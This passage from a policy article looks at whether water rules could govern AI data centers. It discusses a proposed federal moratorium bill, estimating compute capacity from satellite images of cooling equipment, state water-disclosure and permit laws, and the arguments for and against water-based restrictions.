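- Workers share in the economic gains from AI, and policies prevent job losses.
- New data centers don't raise electricity bills or harm the environment, get no subsidies, create union jobs and need the approval of the communities they affect.

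Water has only a minor role. The Secretary of Energy would have to publish each data center's water use and wastewater discharge every quarter, along with its energy use, emissions and noise.

Cooling appears in the definition of an AI data center. A site counts if it develops or runs AI models "at scale", or if it exceeds 20 MW and has either racks that can draw at least 20 kilowatts or cooling that brings liquid to individual components. Liquid cooling is a better test than water use would be, because AI racks produce too much heat for air alone to remove, however the heat later leaves the building. Some liquid-cooled supercomputers used for weather forecasting might also qualify.

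The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws. This is meant to address the risk that a construction ban in one country could push the industry abroad, as Singapore's restrictions pushed developers to Johor.

The bill has not passed either chamber. The Senate version, S. 4214, is still with the Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026)). In March, the Associated Press judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber (PBS News' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026)).

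The moratorium bill's prospects have improved since the November elections, in which Democrats won both chambers. On November 17, current and incoming House Democrats held a press conference to urge its passage, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, called for a moratorium the same month (Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026)). But unpassed bills expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce this one. President Trump, whose administration wants more data centers, could veto a new bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

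A national freeze would affect computing much more than any restriction on water would. If US capacity would otherwise double in a year, a one-year freeze would leave it at half of what it would have been. How much the freeze improved safety would depend on what governments and companies did during that year.

### What outsiders can learn from cooling equipment

Cooling equipment makes a large AI data center hard to hide. The racks produce so much heat in a small space that operators have to put the cooling equipment outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI uses satellite images to track construction. Its images of Abilene show rows of cooling equipment appearing beside the buildings as they come into operation.

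An analyst can estimate a site's power capacity by counting its outdoor fans. Microsoft's Fairwater building in Wisconsin has 172 large ones, and reports put its capacity at either 337.6 or 450 MW, which is 2.0 to 2.6 MW per fan. A similar building with 100 fans would have a capacity of about 200 to 260 MW. At a PUE of 1.2 and 1.4 kW per GPU, 200 MW would power about 119,000 GPUs.

Each step adds uncertainty. Operators install spare coolers, and a fan removes less heat in a hot climate than in a cool one. The images show how much heat the site could remove, not how hard its computers are working. A new generation of chips may also do much more computing with the same power. Still, the method works for a dry-cooled site that barely uses water, and it doesn't require the operator's permission. The method doesn't reveal who is using the computers or for what, which Epoch AI notes often stays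 unknown even after a data center opens.

A water meter is less useful. At the rate in the 100 MW example, a site that evaporates 1 MGD (3.8 million liters per day) removes roughly 106 MW of heat, so a high reading points to a large site. But a large site can also have a low reading if the operator uses dry cooling or sets the towers to spray only in hot weather.

Requests for water can mislead in the same way. Meta's campus in Indiana and Microsoft's in Wisconsin would each have a capacity of about 1 GW, but an official who judged their size by peak-day withdrawals would have thought one was eleven times as large as the other.

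Permits and water agreements are more useful as early notice, because a developer has to arrange water before the computers arrive, and often before construction starts. Meta's agreement with Lebanon came three months before the company broke ground. But this notice is early only if officials publish the details in time. The Lebanon agreement didn't name Meta, and Racine released its projections for Microsoft only after a lawsuit.

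### Laws on disclosure and water permits

US disclosure rules are patchy. According to Gaster, legislatures in Virginia, New Jersey and California passed bills requiring data centers to report their water use, but the governors vetoed all three. He says Illinois S.B. 2181 already requires annual reporting of energy and water consumption, but that high thresholds and low penalties weaken it. He also says Georgia prohibits blanket non-disclosure agreements as a condition of economic development support.

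In 2025, Minnesota became the first state to formally require water permits for large data centers. Its Department of Natural Resources has to evaluate each project before the developer applies for a permit, consider ways to save water, and protect public health and water resources. Reviews are stricter in watersheds that are short of water. Developers can use a faster preliminary process to find out whether a site has enough water before they commit to it.

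In the part of Ohio that drains into Lake Erie, a facility that plans new or increased withdrawals above 1 million gallons (3.8 million liters) per day needs a consumptive-use permit and has to show that its withdrawals will do no significant harm. At the rate in the 100 MW example, a data center with cooling towers would reach this threshold at 80 MW, while a campus like Microsoft's in Wisconsin would stay below it at about 1 GW, even on its peak day. The threshold makes sense for protecting a lake, but it would be a poor way to find the largest AI data centers.

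More rules are likely. Legislators in 46 states filed data center bills in 2026, and 16 states had enacted 30 laws by the time most of the year's first sessions were ending, according to ION Analytics' *Data center moratorium threats, incentive pullbacks, energy costs dominate* (2026). Water costs were among the main themes.

Gaster proposes that every data center above a minimum size, such as 1 MW, report its water withdrawal, consumption, peak-day use and type of cooling each year. Developers would also have to disclose the expected water demand of the finished site. For projects above 5 MW, he wants water and electricity regulators to share information on annual load, peak load and the source of the power. These measures would help people who monitor AI as well as those who manage rivers. The electricity figures would be the most useful for measuring computing, and the type of cooling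 would explain why the water figures differ so much.

### Federal permits for wetlands and streams

Meanwhile, the federal government is giving up one source of notice. The Clean Water Act requires developers to get permits before filling in or polluting protected wetlands and streams. These permits cover damage from construction and don't determine whether a data center may have water for cooling.

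In 2023 the Supreme Court sharply reduced the number of wetlands and streams that the Clean Water Act protects. *The 'time-consuming' permits dozens of data centers are skipping* (Willson, 2026) reports an analysis of 95 federal documents and permit records from January 2024 to June 2026. The analysis found that at least 26 data centers in sensitive wetlands and streams had streamlined permits, and dozens more were under construction without a wetlands permit. Near Canton, Ohio, a resident learned of an Amazon-backed project only after construction equipment had arrived. The one federal permit the project needed had been approved months earlier without public comment.

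The developers of a Stargate site of more than 600 acres (240 hectares) in Milam County, Texas, withdrew their permit request after concluding that the wetlands there were no longer under federal control.

Opponents have lost a chance to comment and to sue, which they often used to delay projects. Cities and states keep their powers over cooling water, but they may now learn about projects later than before.

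### The case for using water

Water is an attractive way to govern AI compute mainly because the legal powers already exist. A city can refuse a new connection, and a state can review a withdrawal, without waiting for Congress to agree on how dangerous AI is. Horwitt and Raffensperger (2026), in *Protect Your Water from Data Centers and Large Industrial Projects*, argue that some state constitutions go further. Pennsylvania's makes the state a trustee of its natural resources for "generations yet to come". Horwitt and Raffensperger want governments to apply the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on the company seeking the water.

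Supporters also value local consent. Horwitt and Raffensperger object to non-disclosure agreements and tax credits that city councils approve before the public knows what a project involves. The Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* argues that moratoria give towns time to study a project and then block it or negotiate benefits. It counts 20 projects, worth more than $41 billion, that developers canceled after local campaigns in the first quarter of 2026. Public systems supply about 97% of data centers' water by its figures, so most developers have to deal with a local utility.

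These are good reasons for towns to control their own water, but they don't make a town particularly qualified to judge an AI model. A community might also consent to a data center, as many do for the tax revenue, and a company needs only one willing community for each site.

The most convincing argument for people concerned about AI is that a public record of water requests, together with satellite images and electricity data, could reveal a large campus a year or more before it opens. The water record works best as a supplement to other sources, because the sites that use the least water leave the least information in it.

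### The case against

Substitution and relocation weaken restrictions the most, as the 1 GW example shows. Supporters can reply that an imperfect restriction is still useful, since even a few months' delay might matter if AI is advancing quickly. But delaying one site by a few months does much less than delaying the whole industry, because competing companies would keep building, including some that take less care over safety.

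Coordination between states would help address relocation but not dry cooling. States that compete for investment also have little reason to coordinate.

Water rules also have no connection with AI risk. Two data centers with the same cooling system can withdraw the same amount of water even if one trains a dangerous model and the other streams films. Water is a much cruder measure of risk than electricity or chip counts because it doesn't reliably measure how much computing is done. Sastry and colleagues accept that even the computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

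Strict water rules might favor the largest companies, which can pay for pipelines, reclaimed-water plants and lawyers, while a smaller operator may have to close or sell. Gaster warns that making existing data centers replace their cooling at once could speed up consolidation, and critics of licensing for large-scale computing raise similar fears about competition and regulatory capture. Lawmakers can reduce the problem, as Gaster suggests, by exempting small sites and phasing in rules when owners renovate, with simplified reporting for small business data centers under about 5 MW. The effect on frontier AI would be limited because only a few companies can afford to train the largest models.

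Using water as a pretext to slow AI would be legally risky. Water agencies get their powers from laws about water, and a developer could challenge a refusal by arguing that water wasn't the real reason. Public statements by board members can become evidence, as they have in the Imperial Valley lawsuit. A refusal is easier to defend if the agency is short of water or pipes. But the developer can remove that reason by switching to dry cooling, and the agency would then need another reason to refuse.

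A legislature can avoid this difficulty by stating its aim openly and acting on construction, electricity or chips, as Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez propose. That requires a majority willing to vote for limits on AI, which using water was supposed to make unnecessary.
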